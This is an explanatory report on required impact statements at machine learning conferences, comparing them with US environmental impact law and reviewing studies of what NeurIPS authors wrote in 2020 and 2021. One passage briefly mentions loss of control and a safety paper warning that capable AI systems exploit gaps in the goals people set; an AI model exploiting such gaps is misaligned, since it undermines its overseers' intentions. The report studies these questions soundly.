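# Do required impact statements change how AI researchers anticipate harm?

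## What is a required impact statement, and where did the idea come from?

An impact statement is a passage in which researchers describe the possible effects of their work on society, including harmful ones. Since 2020, several of the main machine learning conferences have required some form of it from anyone submitting a paper. Environmental law has a much older version of this requirement. Since 1970, US government agencies have had to describe the likely environmental effects of a major project before approving it, and almost every country now has a comparable rule. Legislators and conference organisers had much the same hope, that people who must write about the harm a project could do will notice more of it and then do something about it.

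### The environmental precedent

President Richard Nixon signed the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) on 1 January 1970. Morgan (2012), in *Environmental impact assessment*, describes it as the first law to formally include impact assessment. The duty to assess impacts falls on federal agencies. It affects private companies indirectly, when a project such as a mine or pipeline needs a federal permit, funding or land.

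NEPA requires an agency to write and publish a detailed statement for any major action that would significantly affect the environment. The statement must cover the foreseeable effects, the unavoidable harms, the alternatives, the balance between short-term use and long-term productivity, and any resources the project would permanently use up. According to Morgan, the core of the law was that agencies would make a well-founded assessment and use it in their decisions, and publication enforced this by letting outsiders check that they had. The US Supreme Court has held more than once that NEPA does not oblige an agency to choose the least harmful option, so an agency that has honestly described a serious harm may still go ahead.

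Suppose a state wants federal money for a new highway. The federal highway agency reviews the project through a process called environmental impact assessment (EIA). The first step is screening, where the agency decides whether the project needs a full assessment, a short one or none. If it needs a full one, the next step is scoping, where the agency decides which effects and alternative routes to study, usually after hearing from residents and other agencies. Specialists then predict how each option would affect noise, air quality, wetlands and so on. The agency compares the options, including building nothing, and publishes a draft of the full report, called an environmental impact statement (EIS), for public comment. The final version has to respond to the comments. The agency then makes its decision and publishes a record of what it chose, what it rejected and which mitigations it adopted,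 meaning steps that make a predicted harm less likely or less severe.

Few projects go through all of this, because NEPA has three levels of scrutiny. The great majority of federal actions fall under "categorical exclusions", kinds of action that an agency has listed as normally doing no significant harm, such as repaving an existing road. These need no further study unless something unusual turns up. If the agency cannot tell whether an action's effects will be significant, it prepares an "environmental assessment", a shorter document that ends in either a finding of no significant impact or a decision to write an EIS. Only actions with significant effects require an EIS.

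The procedure has changed recently. In 2023 Congress set page limits and deadlines, normally 150 pages and two years for an EIS. Regulations from the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, had bound all agencies since 1978. The council withdrew them in 2025, so agencies now follow their own procedures, and steps such as public comment on a draft vary among them. The highway example shows the steps that agencies followed during most of the decades researchers have studied.

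Other countries soon copied the idea, and Australia, Canada, Ireland, Sweden and New Zealand were among the first. In November 2011 Morgan searched a database of environmental law and found that 191 of the 193 members of the United Nations had either passed a national law or signed an international instrument that refers to EIA. The exceptions were North Korea and South Sudan, which had joined the UN only that July. The count is a weak guide to practice, since some of these laws cover a single sector, such as pollution from marine development. Banks adopted the duty too. Several large banks launched the Equator Principles in 2003 with the World Bank's private-lending arm. The principles require a lender to see an impact assessment before it finances a major project above a set size, at that time 10 million US dollars. By 2012 more than 70 institutions had signed.

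Morgan repeats an observation by Lynton Caldwell, a political scientist who helped to shape NEPA, that governments around the world adopted its enforcing mechanism, the impact statement, but tended to overlook the environmental policies it was meant to serve.

Scholars also disagreed about how a statement was supposed to work. The standard view in the 1970s was that neutral experts would supply the relevant information and decision-makers would pick the best option. Political scientists later proposed other models, and Morgan lists six. In one, an organisation uses assessment to suggest that it holds certain values, whether or not it does. In another, the duty to assess impacts changes the organisation's internal politics. How to judge the results depends on the model. Accuracy is crucial if a statement works by informing a decision. But a mediocre forecast might still lead to a better road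 if the process gives ecologists a say in the design, and even an excellent forecast may change nothing if the statement is a display of good values.

### The 2018 proposal

In 2018, nearly half a century after NEPA, members of the Future of Computing Academy, a group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), posted an essay proposing a similar idea for computer science. The essay, later reissued as the paper *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021), criticized computing researchers for writing almost exclusively about the benefits of their inventions, as if medical researchers described a treatment without its side effects. It proposed using the existing system of peer review, in which fellow researchers judge a paper before it is published. Reviewers would insist that authors discuss all reasonable impacts of their work, both good and bad. The closest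 model was the "Broader Impacts" section of grant applications to the US National Science Foundation, which the group wanted to extend to negative impacts.

Hecht and colleagues proposed a demanding standard. Authors would have to support each harm they mentioned with citations to earlier research or reputable journalism. As a first test of what counts as a reasonable impact, they suggested that a paper should address any relevant harm the press has reported on widely. A reviewer can apply that test in minutes, but it catches only harms that somebody else has already found.

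They expected the requirement to change what researchers built as well as what they wrote. In one of their examples, a researcher designs a new system for crowdwork, in which many people do small online tasks, often for very low pay. Ideally she would design it so that it did not lower pay. If she couldn't, she would state which laws or further inventions it needed to do more good than harm, such as a minimum wage that covers crowdwork. They said reviewers of grant proposals should be very critical of projects that looked harmful on balance even with such additions. Finished papers could still be published, but they said the profession should count a habit of choosing anti-social projects against a researcher in hiring and promotion.

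The group also answered two objections that people have raised about impact statements ever since. The first is that nobody can foresee every use of a technology. The group replied that authors already predict the future whenever they claim a benefit, and that many harms were foreseeable. It had been obvious for years, for example, that self-driving vehicles threatened drivers' jobs. The second objection is that authors will produce boilerplate, meaning text that would fit almost any paper. Hecht and colleagues expected some boilerplate and discouraged it, but thought it would still be better than not mentioning harm. That defence is weak if writing stock phrases also leads authors to see the exercise as empty.

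### The conference rules since 2020

Machine learning researchers publish much of the work at conferences that other scientists would publish in journals, and a paper at a leading conference can establish a researcher's career. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest, received more than 9,400 full papers in 2020. That year its organisers became the first in the field to introduce a requirement similar to the 2018 proposal on this scale. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020) required every author to include "a statement of the potential broader impact of their work". The statement had to cover ethical aspects and future consequences for society, and discuss both positive and negative outcomes. It did not count towards the eight-page limit.

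Researchers with very theoretical papers could write that the discussion did not apply to them. Others had little precedent to follow. Michael Littman, speaking for the conference in VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* (2020), acknowledged that norms for the statements were not yet well established and said he expected them to form over the next several conferences.

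*Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) compares the NeurIPS rule with similar requirements elsewhere in research. Institutional review boards, the committees that approve studies on human subjects, step in before the research begins, but they look mainly at harm to the participants. Funding bodies also ask early, and about society at large, but mostly about benefits. The NeurIPS rule was the broadest of the group because it covered both harms and benefits to society and applied to nearly all research. However, researchers submit a paper after they have finished the project, whereas a highway agency writes its EIS while the road is still being planned.

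The compulsory stand-alone statement lasted one year at NeurIPS. In March 2021 the next programme chairs, who run the selection of papers, replaced it with a checklist that also covers reproducibility, limitations and research ethics. According to Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, authors had wanted more guidance and more freedom over where to discuss these topics. The chairs put the checklist in the document template so that authors would see the questions while writing. They also raised the page limit from eight pages to nine, but began counting any discussion of harm towards it, which they had not done in 2020, so that discussion now took up space authors could have used for results.

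Other conferences borrowed rules that NeurIPS had used in different years. The conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which cover language technology, share a reviewing service called ACL Rolling Review. Its *Responsible NLP Research checklist* derives largely from the 2021 NeurIPS checklist and includes a question about whether authors discussed any potential risks of their work. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) also started with a list of questions, in guidelines issued in 2023 that came from the NeurIPS checklist. By 2024, ICML's rules included an impact statement much like the one NeurIPS had given up. The organisers of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) have kept ethics statements voluntary, and told authors for the 2026 meeting that they need not include one if they saw no ethical issue.

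The result in 2026 is a patchwork. ICLR's row gives the rules for papers submitted in September 2026.

| Conference | What authors must supply | Does it use up pages? | If they leave it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | A checklist answer on positive and negative impacts, with a justification of one or two sentences | Checklist no; discussion in the main text yes | Rejection without review if the whole checklist is missing |
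| ICML | An impact statement in its own section | No | Rejection without review for papers that break submission policy |
| ICLR | Acknowledgement of a code of ethics; an ethics statement is only recommended | No, up to one page | Nothing |
| ACL conferences | A checklist answer on potential risks, with a section number or a justification | Checklist no | Rejection without review for systematic failure to answer |

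The guidance attached to these duties narrows them considerably. In its 2026 paper template, NeurIPS (2026) tells authors to consider harm from a technology that works as intended, gives wrong results, or is misused. It also limits how far they must look. Someone who improves image generators should point out that people could use them to make deepfakes for disinformation, but someone who finds a faster general method for training neural networks need not mention that it would let people train deepfake models faster. Authors can generally answer "no" or "not applicable" if they explain why.

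ICML draws a similar line. It requires the statement from every main-track paper but offers a ready-made sentence for work with no consequences that need highlighting. (Position papers, which argue for a view about the field, are exempt.) In its *Research Ethics* page for 2026, ICML expects authors to make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly associated with their methods, applications and data. Speculative or unforeseeable uses of general-purpose methods may fall outside a paper's reasonable scope, and such risks "need not be addressed comprehensively", so in practice an author can leave most of them out. The exemption is defensible, since a mathematician who improves an optimisation method has no special knowledge of what people will build with it. But the most capable AI systems are general-purpose, and many of the most severe risks that worry safety researchers arise from uses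 no author intended, so the exemption covers the same risks that a statement would need to address.

ICLR recommends an ethics statement but does not require one. Its organisers can evidently require disclosures when they want to, since every submission must now include a statement on the use of AI tools.

### Who reads a statement, and what can follow

The people who judge a conference paper are the first to read its impact statement. At NeurIPS, the reviewers, the area chairs who supervise them and any ethics reviewers can see the checklist answers, and the final version appears with the published paper. The ACL conferences also began publishing the answers with papers, starting with their 2025 meeting on empirical methods, as ACL Rolling Review announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). Before that, readers of accepted ACL papers did not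 routinely see the answers.

A reviewer with a serious ethical concern can flag a paper, which sends it to separate ethics reviewers. In 2020, according to Littman's account in VentureBeat, a flagged paper needed a positive assessment from these reviewers to be accepted. The NeurIPS (2026) handbook now gives them no authority to reject papers. They write comments, the authors may reply, and the ordinary reviewers and the area chair take the exchange into account. Only the programme chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds regardless of its scientific merit, and only in extreme cases. ICML has the same arrangement.

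An ethics flag concerns the work itself, and a paper can have a poor impact statement without being unethical. In 2020, as Prunkl and colleagues note, reviewers had to check whether authors had adequately addressed broader impact, but they could not reject a paper because of its statement alone. The current NeurIPS rules leave slightly more room to do so. They include unaddressed ethical considerations in the description of the lowest scores, and their examples of a clear ethics concern include a paper that fails to discuss dual use, meaning how people could use a beneficial method for harm. The area chair may then ask for a revision or reject the paper. The handbook also tells reviewers to reward authors for being open about harm. A reviewer who follows both instructions will be hardest on papers that don't mention harm at all, so authors can avoid the harshest treatment by including a vague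 sentence about it.

More people can challenge a poor environmental impact statement (EIS) than a poor impact statement in a conference paper. Other agencies and local residents can comment on the EIS, opponents can sue, and a judge can send it back for more work while the project is on hold. A conference decides on a paper in a few months, and afterward nobody is responsible for revisiting its impact statement.

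### From a duty to less harm

Supporters of impact statements want less harm in the world, and a better paragraph is only a means to it. Hecht and colleagues expected researchers to change the technologies they build. Prunkl and colleagues put anticipation and action at the head of the possible benefits, and add reflection and coordination. For a duty to reach that end, four things have to happen, each of which depends on the one before:

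1. The duty makes people think. Authors have to spend real attention on consequences, and not ten minutes before the deadline or a sentence from last year's paper.
2. Thinking identifies real harms. The product should be foresight: naming a specific, relevant harm before it happens, in terms that others can check and act on. Suppose a paper presents a method for copying voices. "Bad actors could misuse this technology" is boilerplate. "Thirty seconds of recorded speech are enough to pass the voice check at a telephone bank" is foresight, if it turns out to be right.
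3. Identified harms change the work. The authors might withhold a dataset, add a safeguard or drop a line of research. The change may also come later, in their next project, or from a regulator or another laboratory that read the warning.
4. Changed work reduces harm. The safeguard has to function, and the harm must not simply arrive by another route, as it would if a rival group released the same method without the safeguard.

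If each of the four steps succeeded half the time, only one statement in sixteen would lead to less harm. Some steps are also easier to observe than others. Statements are public, so a researcher can count how many name a specific harm. To find out whether a statement prevented harm, the researcher would need to know what the authors would have done, and what would have happened, if nobody had made them write it.

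## What did AI researchers write when a statement was compulsory?

NeurIPS required an impact statement in all 1,898 papers it accepted for its 2020 conference. These statements are the most complete set from any year, because far fewer authors wrote them once the conference stopped requiring a separate section. The set excludes statements from rejected papers, which were about four fifths of submissions.

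### Length and opt-outs

For *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected all 1,898 statements and matched them with each paper's subject and its authors' institutions. The mean length was 169 words, about seven sentences, but a few very long statements raised it above the median of 138. The longest, at 4,337 words, accompanied the paper on OpenAI's language model GPT-3, and the shortest was "Not applicable". Statements did not count towards the page limit that year, so lack of space can't explain their brevity. NeurIPS had pointed authors to a 191-word example in its frequently asked questions, and some may have taken it as a guide to the expected length.

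The two-word answer was within the rules, which excused very theoretical work and work so general that its authors foresaw no particular application. Ashurst and colleagues read all 361 statements of 60 words or fewer and classed 185 as opt-outs, which is 10% of all papers. They assumed that every longer statement was a real attempt, so the figure is too low if some of those also said only that nothing applied. They found 74 of the short statements ambiguous and counted 45 of those as opt-outs. Counting none of the ambiguous statements would lower the share to 7%, and counting all of them would raise it to 11%.

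Opt-outs varied much more by subject than by region or type of employer. The opt-out rate was 25% for theory papers and 24% for optimization (the study of finding the best solution to a mathematical problem), but only 2% for applications and 1% for the social aspects of machine learning. Ashurst and colleagues found this somewhat encouraging, since three quarters of the theory papers included a statement although the rules excused them. Those statements tended to be short. The average length for theory papers was 117 words, opt-outs included, compared with 211 for papers on social aspects.

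The length of an impact statement is a poor guide to how much harm a field could do. Statements in papers on computer vision, the field that produces face recognition, averaged 166 words, while those in papers on language averaged 223, even excluding the GPT-3 paper. Length also depends on things that have little to do with foresight. Statements averaged 182 words in papers whose authors all worked in the United States and 135 in papers from Chinese institutions. Ashurst and colleagues suggest that the need to write in English may explain part of this gap.

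### Benefits and harms

To see whether authors gave positive and negative outcomes equal attention, Ashurst and colleagues counted how often synonyms of "positive", "negative", "strength" and "limitation" appeared in the statements, leaving out any that were negated. They took the synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. The average statement contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative". The gap was proportionally larger for the other pair, with 1.3 synonyms of "strength" and 0.6 of "limitation". Only 37% of statements contained any synonym of "limitation".

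They call this measure a "crude proxy", because an author can describe a benefit without using any of the listed words. Someone who writes that a method could be applied in healthcare probably means it as a benefit, but the count misses it. The count can also miss harms, since "surveillance" is not a synonym of "negative", and it may wrongly include technical phrases such as "false positive". Such errors could account for much of the difference between 4.6 and 3.6.

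Reading the statements gives better evidence than counting their words. In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read a sample of 300 and sorted their content into themes. Some authors left out negative effects, some asserted that there were none, and others mentioned them only briefly. So the tilt towards benefits that the word count suggests seems real, although neither study shows exactly how large it is.

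Some authors may have misunderstood the task. Ashurst and colleagues point out that funding bodies use similar wording when they ask applicants to describe a project's benefits. Some authors discussed only effects on their own technical field, and others only effects they expected within about six months. Others considered only harms that their paper would newly create. Stanford's human-computer interaction group reproduces about ten of the statements in full on its page *AI Broader Impact Statements*. In one that takes this last approach, the authors observed that their problem dated back to 1933 and that they therefore anticipated no new societal impacts. But a problem's age has little bearing on what a better solution would let people do.

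Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020), in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, found similar habits in 35 accepted papers that authors had posted online before the conference. Some authors used the statement to promote their work. Others assumed that a defence against attacks on AI systems must be good, and so did not consider its limits. When authors mentioned harm, they often attributed it to somebody else, such as a malicious user or an engineer who misapplied the method. That allowed them to acknowledge misuse without asking whether they could have designed the method differently. The study gives no counts, and some authors may have revised their statements before publication, so it does not establish how common these habits were.

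### Which harms came up

In its 2020 template, NeurIPS suggested that researchers discuss who might benefit from the research, who might be disadvantaged, what would follow if the system failed, and whether the method relied on biases in the data. The table compares these suggestions with the themes Nanayakkara and colleagues found in the statements. A statement could contain several themes.

| What the statements mentioned | Share of the 300 | Did the template suggest it? |
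|---|---|---|
| Who would feel the effects | 64% | Yes |
| Bias | 24% | Yes |
| Robustness and reliability | 21% | Yes, as the consequences of failure |
| Privacy | 19% | No |
| The environment | 10% | No |
| Interpretability (whether people can understand a model's outputs) | 10% | No |
| When the effects would occur | 10% | No |
| Labor | 6% | No |

The three most common entries are the ones the template suggested, as one would expect if many authors answered only the template's questions. Ashurst and colleagues noticed some authors who followed the four suggestions closely, and Nanayakkara and colleagues found some who echoed the conference's own sentence about opting out. The pattern doesn't prove that authors copied, because people who wrote about AI ethics in 2020 were already very concerned with bias and reliability, and privacy reached 19% without a prompt.

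The same concerns appear in word counts from the full set. "Bias", "biases" and "fairness" together appeared 884 times, "robust", "robustness" and "adversarial" 865 times, and "privacy" 403 times. "Surveillance" appeared only 79 times.

The 64% who mentioned someone affected were not always thinking of the public. In some of the preprints that Boyarskaya and colleagues read, "benefits" meant benefits to companies or governments, and "harms" meant obstacles to deploying the technology. According to Ashurst and colleagues, 65% of the 1,898 papers had an author at a US institution, while only ten had one in South America and three had one in Africa. Researchers presumably find it harder to foresee effects on people whose lives they know little about, though neither study tested this.

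### How authors described them

Nanayakkara and colleagues also looked at how authors described consequences, including how specific and how certain the authors were and whether they gave a time frame. Specificity varied widely, with some authors writing about machine learning in general and others about their own contribution. Only 10.3% indicated when an effect might occur. A prediction without a date is very hard to prove wrong. If an author writes that a translation system could put translators out of work, and ten years later it hasn't, the author can still say that it might.

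Uncertainty is harder to judge, since an admission of ignorance can be honest or convenient. Boyarskaya and colleagues list one statement as encouraging because its authors wrote that their work was mainly theoretical, which made its impact difficult to ascertain. They list another as concerning because its authors wrote that both their work and its likely impact were theoretical. The second statement treats theory as an exemption rather than a limit on what can be foreseen, but the two are so close that the difference may come down to phrasing. A reader would need to know how hard each team had tried to think of consequences. Overconfidence is easier to spot. One team wrote that if their method failed, it would confuse researchers or engineers but have no negative ethical or societal consequences, which is a prediction about every future use of the method.

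### Two statements compared

Some statements clearly fall short of foresight as defined earlier. In an example that Stanford HCI reproduces, a paper on using machine learning to design better training algorithms dealt with harm in one sentence that thousands of papers could use unchanged: "As a fundamental technique, it seems to pose no substantial societal risk."

Two other statements on the page make a closer comparison, because both discuss misuse. The first comes from a paper on measuring how strongly two particular pieces of data depend on each other, such as an image and its label. Its passage on harm has three steps:

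1. The authors tell readers to be aware of malicious use. This would fit any paper.
2. They write that "people with bad intentions" could use the method to find data closely linked to a private attribute. This is relevant, since finding such links is what the method does. But they don't say which attribute, whose data, or how much easier the method would make the search.
3. They add that these people might use the data they find "for malicious purposes". This is where the harm should be, and it only repeats the first step.

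The second comes from a paper on a tool that lets people without training make realistic changes to photographs. Its passage has five steps:

1. The authors name the harm, which is that people could pass off generated images as real photographs. The harm is familiar, but it follows directly from what the tool does.
2. They propose a mitigation, an existing detector that had learned from one image generator's fakes and also caught fakes from others.
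3. They test it. The detector caught their own tool's images at an average rate above 90%, a figure that anyone with the tool and the detector can check.
4. They explain when it would fail. Detection gets worse when someone compresses or rescans an image, or alters it deliberately to fool the detector.
5. They call for further technical work, public awareness and regulation. This part is nearly as general as the first statement.

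The third and fourth steps make this statement more useful than the first. A company that runs a photo-sharing site could learn from them that an existing detector would catch most of these images, and that it should test the detector on compressed copies before relying on it. A company that holds private data would not know what to do differently after reading the first statement.

Even the second statement is weak on one part of the definition, because the authors did not name the harm before it happened. People were already using AI to fake images in 2020. The authors did foresee how well a particular defence would work against their own tool and where it would fail. That is more modest than predicting a new kind of harm, but probably more useful than a vague prediction of one.

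### Harms that authors rarely named

Labor came up in only 6% of the sample, and harms on the largest scale seem to have been even rarer. Nanayakkara and colleagues report no theme for loss of control, meaning AI systems that act in ways people cannot correct or stop. Ashurst and colleagues list the 30 most frequent words related to society, and none refers to catastrophe.

This evidence is limited. A few scattered mentions would not amount to a theme. The last word on the list, "safety", appeared 202 times, so a word used 150 times would not be on it. "Safety" could refer to the brakes of a self-driving car or to an AI system that escapes control. In the statements that Stanford HCI reproduces, "catastrophic" appears once, in a discussion of wrong predictions in healthcare and driving.

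At least one group of safety researchers did write about something close to loss of control. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) proposed a way to stop an AI agent from doing needless damage while it pursues a goal. They gave the agent an extra reward for keeping other tasks possible, and in a small simulated world it walked around a vase it would otherwise have broken. In their impact statement, they warned that more capable systems would be better at finding and exploiting gaps in the goals people set for them.

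But they gave this warning as a reason for doing the research. The negative impacts they listed for their own method were the energy used by the extra computation and the chance of unexpected problems from gaps in its theory. That was a reasonable reading of the rule, which asked about the impact of each paper. A safety researcher will naturally treat loss of control as a harm that the work helps to prevent. A researcher who makes general-purpose systems more capable could opt out because the work was not aimed at a particular application. Loss of control could therefore be missing from nearly every paper's list of negative impacts, even if many authors worried about it.

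Boyarskaya and colleagues found that authors sometimes used extreme harms as an excuse, considering only war, government use or mass disaster and concluding that their work did no harm. One statement described the research as academic and free of foreseeable risks "regarding defense, security, and other sensitive fields". Prompting authors to think about catastrophe could make this worse if they dismiss smaller harms.

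### Why a count of themes cannot separate thought from imitation

Authors can mention a harm without having thought about it. One of the statements on Stanford HCI's page concerns self-distillation, which means training a model on its own earlier outputs. Its authors wrote that the choice of priors, the assumptions that guide training, could introduce unwanted bias and so cause fairness and privacy problems. But a prior can bias a model in the statistical sense, by pulling its estimates in one direction, without making it unfair to anyone, and the authors gave no reason why a prior would expose private information. Someone counting themes could still reasonably mark the statement under both bias and privacy. Another statement, on learning from unreliable data, mentions unfairness only as something the method might reduce, so it would also count towards the bias theme although it names no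 harm.

The current NeurIPS checklist makes it even easier to score well. Its instructions, which authors reproduce in their papers, give examples of negative impacts, including disinformation, fake profiles, surveillance, fairness, privacy and security. An author who copied that list would mention several themes.

Recent answers range from copying to real thought. *Mechanism-Aware Ensemble Conditioning for Data-Limited Emulation of Extreme Events* (2026) answers "not applicable" and gives the justification "There is no societal impact of the work performed," which is the form's own definition of that answer. In *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026), the justification describes the paper's analysis and mentions no effect on society.

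*A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) has a much better answer, even though it is largely theoretical. It warns that people might cite its mathematical results as proof that a type of AI system reasons reliably, and skip testing the system on the task at hand. This warning would only fit a paper like this one. Yet it would get one mark at most, under reliability, while the copied list would get several. We can't tell from these three papers how common each kind of answer is.

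The shares also lack a baseline. A share of 24% is poor if half of the papers in the sample could have led to biased systems, but nearly perfect if only a quarter could have. To find out, someone would have to read the papers as well as the statements and decide which harms each statement should have mentioned. Similar wording doesn't prove copying, since two teams that build face recognition systems should both write about privacy.

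Software does not solve the problem. In *Concept Induction*, Lam, Teoh and colleagues (2024) ran a standard program for sorting texts by topic on the statements that Nanayakkara and colleagues had studied. It found only two topics and put 93.3% of the statements into one of them, whose keywords included "learning", "work" and "data". The choice of program partly explains this, because the team's own tool, which uses a language model, found 14 concepts in the same statements, including privacy and attacks on AI systems. But when the researchers checked four of these concepts by hand, they agreed with only about 61% of the tool's matches. Even a perfect tool of this kind would identify only what a statement mentions.

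A more revealing test would be to remove the title from an impact statement and ask a reader which of several papers in the same field it belongs to. If the reader could tell, the statement would at least be about its own paper rather than boilerplate that fits them all, though the researchers might have known about the harm long before they had to write it down.

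## Did the requirement make researchers consider harms they would have missed?

When the NeurIPS chairs replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist in 2021, they hoped its questions would help authors "surface issues that they might not have otherwise considered" (Beygelzimer et al.). A published statement can't show whether this happened, because the authors may already have known about the harm it describes. If they did, the requirement may still have helped readers by getting the warning into print, but it did not help the authors anticipate the harm.

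### When the statement became optional

The change of rules between the 2020 and 2021 conferences is the nearest thing to a natural experiment. Ashurst and colleagues counted attempts at a statement in 1,713 of the 1,898 papers from 2020 (90%). For 2021, *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) reports a discussion of societal impact in 768 of 2,334 papers (33%).

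| | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Statement compulsory | Discussion encouraged, checklist answer compulsory |
| Outcomes to discuss | Positive and negative | Negative |
| Page limit | Eight pages, statement not counted | Nine pages, discussion counted |
| How researchers found the text | Took the compulsory section and classed anything over 60 words as an attempt | Searched papers and appendices for five phrases, such as "societal impact" |
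| Papers with a discussion | 1,713 of 1,898 (90%) | 768 of 2,334 (33%) |

As the table shows, the wording changed along with the rule. This probably explains some of the drop, since an author who saw only benefits could write a 2020 statement about them but had little reason to write anything in 2021.

The difference in counting methods matters less than it might seem. Liu and colleagues' software would have missed an author who wrote about surveillance without using any of the five phrases. To check, they read 12 of the 1,566 papers, chosen at random, and found no discussion of societal impact in any of them. Twelve is a small sample, and if 22% of the 1,566 papers had contained a discussion the software missed, a random 12 would still have included none of those papers about one time in twenty. But that would raise the 2021 share only to 48%. The 2021 count is also too high in one respect,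 because it includes authors who wrote only that theoretical work has no societal impact. Ashurst and colleagues classed short answers of that kind as opt-outs, and leaving them all out would lower the 2021 share to about 30%.

Space doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle either. NeurIPS (2021) told authors that they could put the discussion in the supplementary material, and 29% of the papers that had a discussion included one there. The 2024 conference of the International Society for Music Information Retrieval (ISMIR) gave every author an optional extra page for ethics. Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers*, found that only 37 of 133 papers (28%) used it. Six of those reported only that an ethics board had approved the project, and two more did not discuss any possible harm, which left 29 that did. ISMIR is a much smaller conference in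 a different field, but its share of volunteers is close to the share at NeurIPS.

So the requirement probably accounts for most of the drop in writing about impacts. Its full effect may be even larger than 57 points, because authors in 2021 still had to answer a checklist question about negative impacts, and many of them had written a statement the year before. Barnett and colleagues cite an earlier review of research on AI-generated audio, in which fewer than 10% of papers discussed any possible negative impact. If that is typical of fields without such a requirement, even the 33% at NeurIPS was partly due to the rules.

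However, researchers can write a required statement without thinking much about harm. The conference on New Interfaces for Musical Expression (NIME) requires an ethics statement, and 49 of the 50 AI papers that Barnett and colleagues found in its 2024 and 2025 proceedings had one. Most were a single paragraph that followed the guidelines' wording and covered little beyond funding and participant recruitment. This is partly because the guidelines list funding, conflicts of interest, consent and animal welfare, but leave everything else to a general phrase about context, so an author could comply fully without considering what the technology might do to other people.

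Neither team compared what the same NeurIPS authors wrote in 2020 and 2021, so it is unclear whether those who stopped writing impact statements in 2021 had written mostly boilerplate the year before. If they had, little foresight was lost. Liu and colleagues found that voluntary discussions in the main text had a median length of 113 words, shorter than the median for the compulsory statements. This difference is hard to interpret because the page limit may have kept the voluntary discussions short.

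### What the volunteers wrote

Liu and colleagues read a random sample of 231 of the 2021 discussions. Although the conference now asked only about negative impacts, 84 also covered positive ones. Authors repeated a short list of harms, mostly deepfakes, fake news and surveillance. In 33 discussions the harm came from a malicious user, and in 41 the authors gave limits or warnings about using the method outside its intended setting. Few discussions covered what might happen if a well-meaning person used the method as intended.

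In its guidelines, the conference also asked authors how to mitigate the harms they named. The authors had chosen to write about harm, but only 26 of their 231 discussions (11%) proposed a mitigation, and in five (2.2%) the authors had carried one out. Some of the mitigations would probably have existed anyway. One team named the environmental harm of training transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models, and offered an algorithm that needed much less computation. Machine learning researchers want such algorithms for many other reasons. Another team warned that people could use its method to identify and discriminate against minorities. It wrote that harmful use should be prevented, but did not say by whom or how.

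Many authors passed the responsibility to others. Some told practitioners to take care, usually without saying how, and some left the problem to future work. Others assigned responsibility to their whole field. One paper on clustering, which means sorting data into groups, noted that clustering methods in general have problems with fairness and privacy, but did not expect to add any new harm. Liu and colleagues give no counts for these patterns, so it isn't clear how common each was.

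Authors still use the same arguments. *GatedLinear* (2026), a paper on forecasting, states in its checklist that it does not discuss societal impact because any risk would depend mainly on where the forecaster was used. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) calls its own impact negligible but identifies clear potential harms in its field, which it discusses in an appendix. Both positions are reasonable for a single paper. A forecasting method could predict electricity demand or crime, and its inventors may know nothing about either. But if no paper in a field adds any harm, it is hard to explain where the field's harms come from.

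Liu and colleagues worry that writing an impact statement could backfire, because an author who spends a paragraph explaining that the harms are outside her control may become more convinced that they are. They did not test this. If it's true, a requirement could make some researchers less attentive to harm.

### How authors went about it

*Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) reports an online survey of researchers about the new requirement. It received 50 responses, about 37 of them from people who had submitted a paper. Most of these people spent less than two hours on the statement. About 84% of them (about 31 people) wrote it without help from anyone other than their co-authors, and the rest took another approach, such as asking for or accepting help.

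In two hours, co-authors can write down the harms they already know about, but they can't learn much about an unfamiliar industry or group of people. Co-authors who work on the same problems are also likely to overlook the same things. They had little reason to try harder, since more than three quarters of submitters believed that reviewers had ignored the statements.

Attitudes toward the requirement varied widely. One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Another valued it because it "forces researchers to reflect on the impact of their research." Abuhamad and Rheault distributed the survey through social media and research mailing lists, so people with strong views were probably more likely to answer, and the sample can't show which attitude was more common. The published results also omit the most useful figure, the number of authors who thought of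 a harm that had not occurred to them before.

Interviews provide better evidence that the requirement prompts some thought. *"That's important, but..."* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 20 computer scientists at ten North American universities, nine of whom worked mainly in AI. All 20 said researchers should consider unintended consequences throughout a project, but none did so on their own initiative. They considered them when a grant application, an ethics board or a conference required it, in chance conversations, or after something had gone wrong. Ten said they spent too little time on this, and four said they spent none.

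People seldom understate their own diligence to an interviewer, so these admissions are credible. They support the case for a requirement, because if researchers rarely think about harm unless a form requires it, some of that thinking would not happen without the form. The sample was small and left out pure theorists, but there is no obvious reason to expect theorists to think about consequences more often.

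Participants gave several reasons for not doing more. Some relied on their institutional review board, although US rules bar these boards from considering a study's effects on society at large. Some reasoned that research meant to do good was unlikely to do harm, or that their prototypes were too far from public use to matter. Yet 18 of the 20 had already seen their work have unintended consequences. Many also said they were under pressure to publish quickly and that thinking about consequences slowed them down.

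The same interviews suggest that the thinking impact statements prompt is shallow and comes late. Participants called statements a "superficial" solution, and one observed that they make researchers consider consequences while writing a paper rather than while designing the study. Most of the changes to research that Do and colleagues describe had other causes. One researcher changed topics after reading Reddit comments about a video of the project. Another gave up an idea at the start of a PhD, when changing a project takes almost no work, because an adviser saw harmful uses for it.

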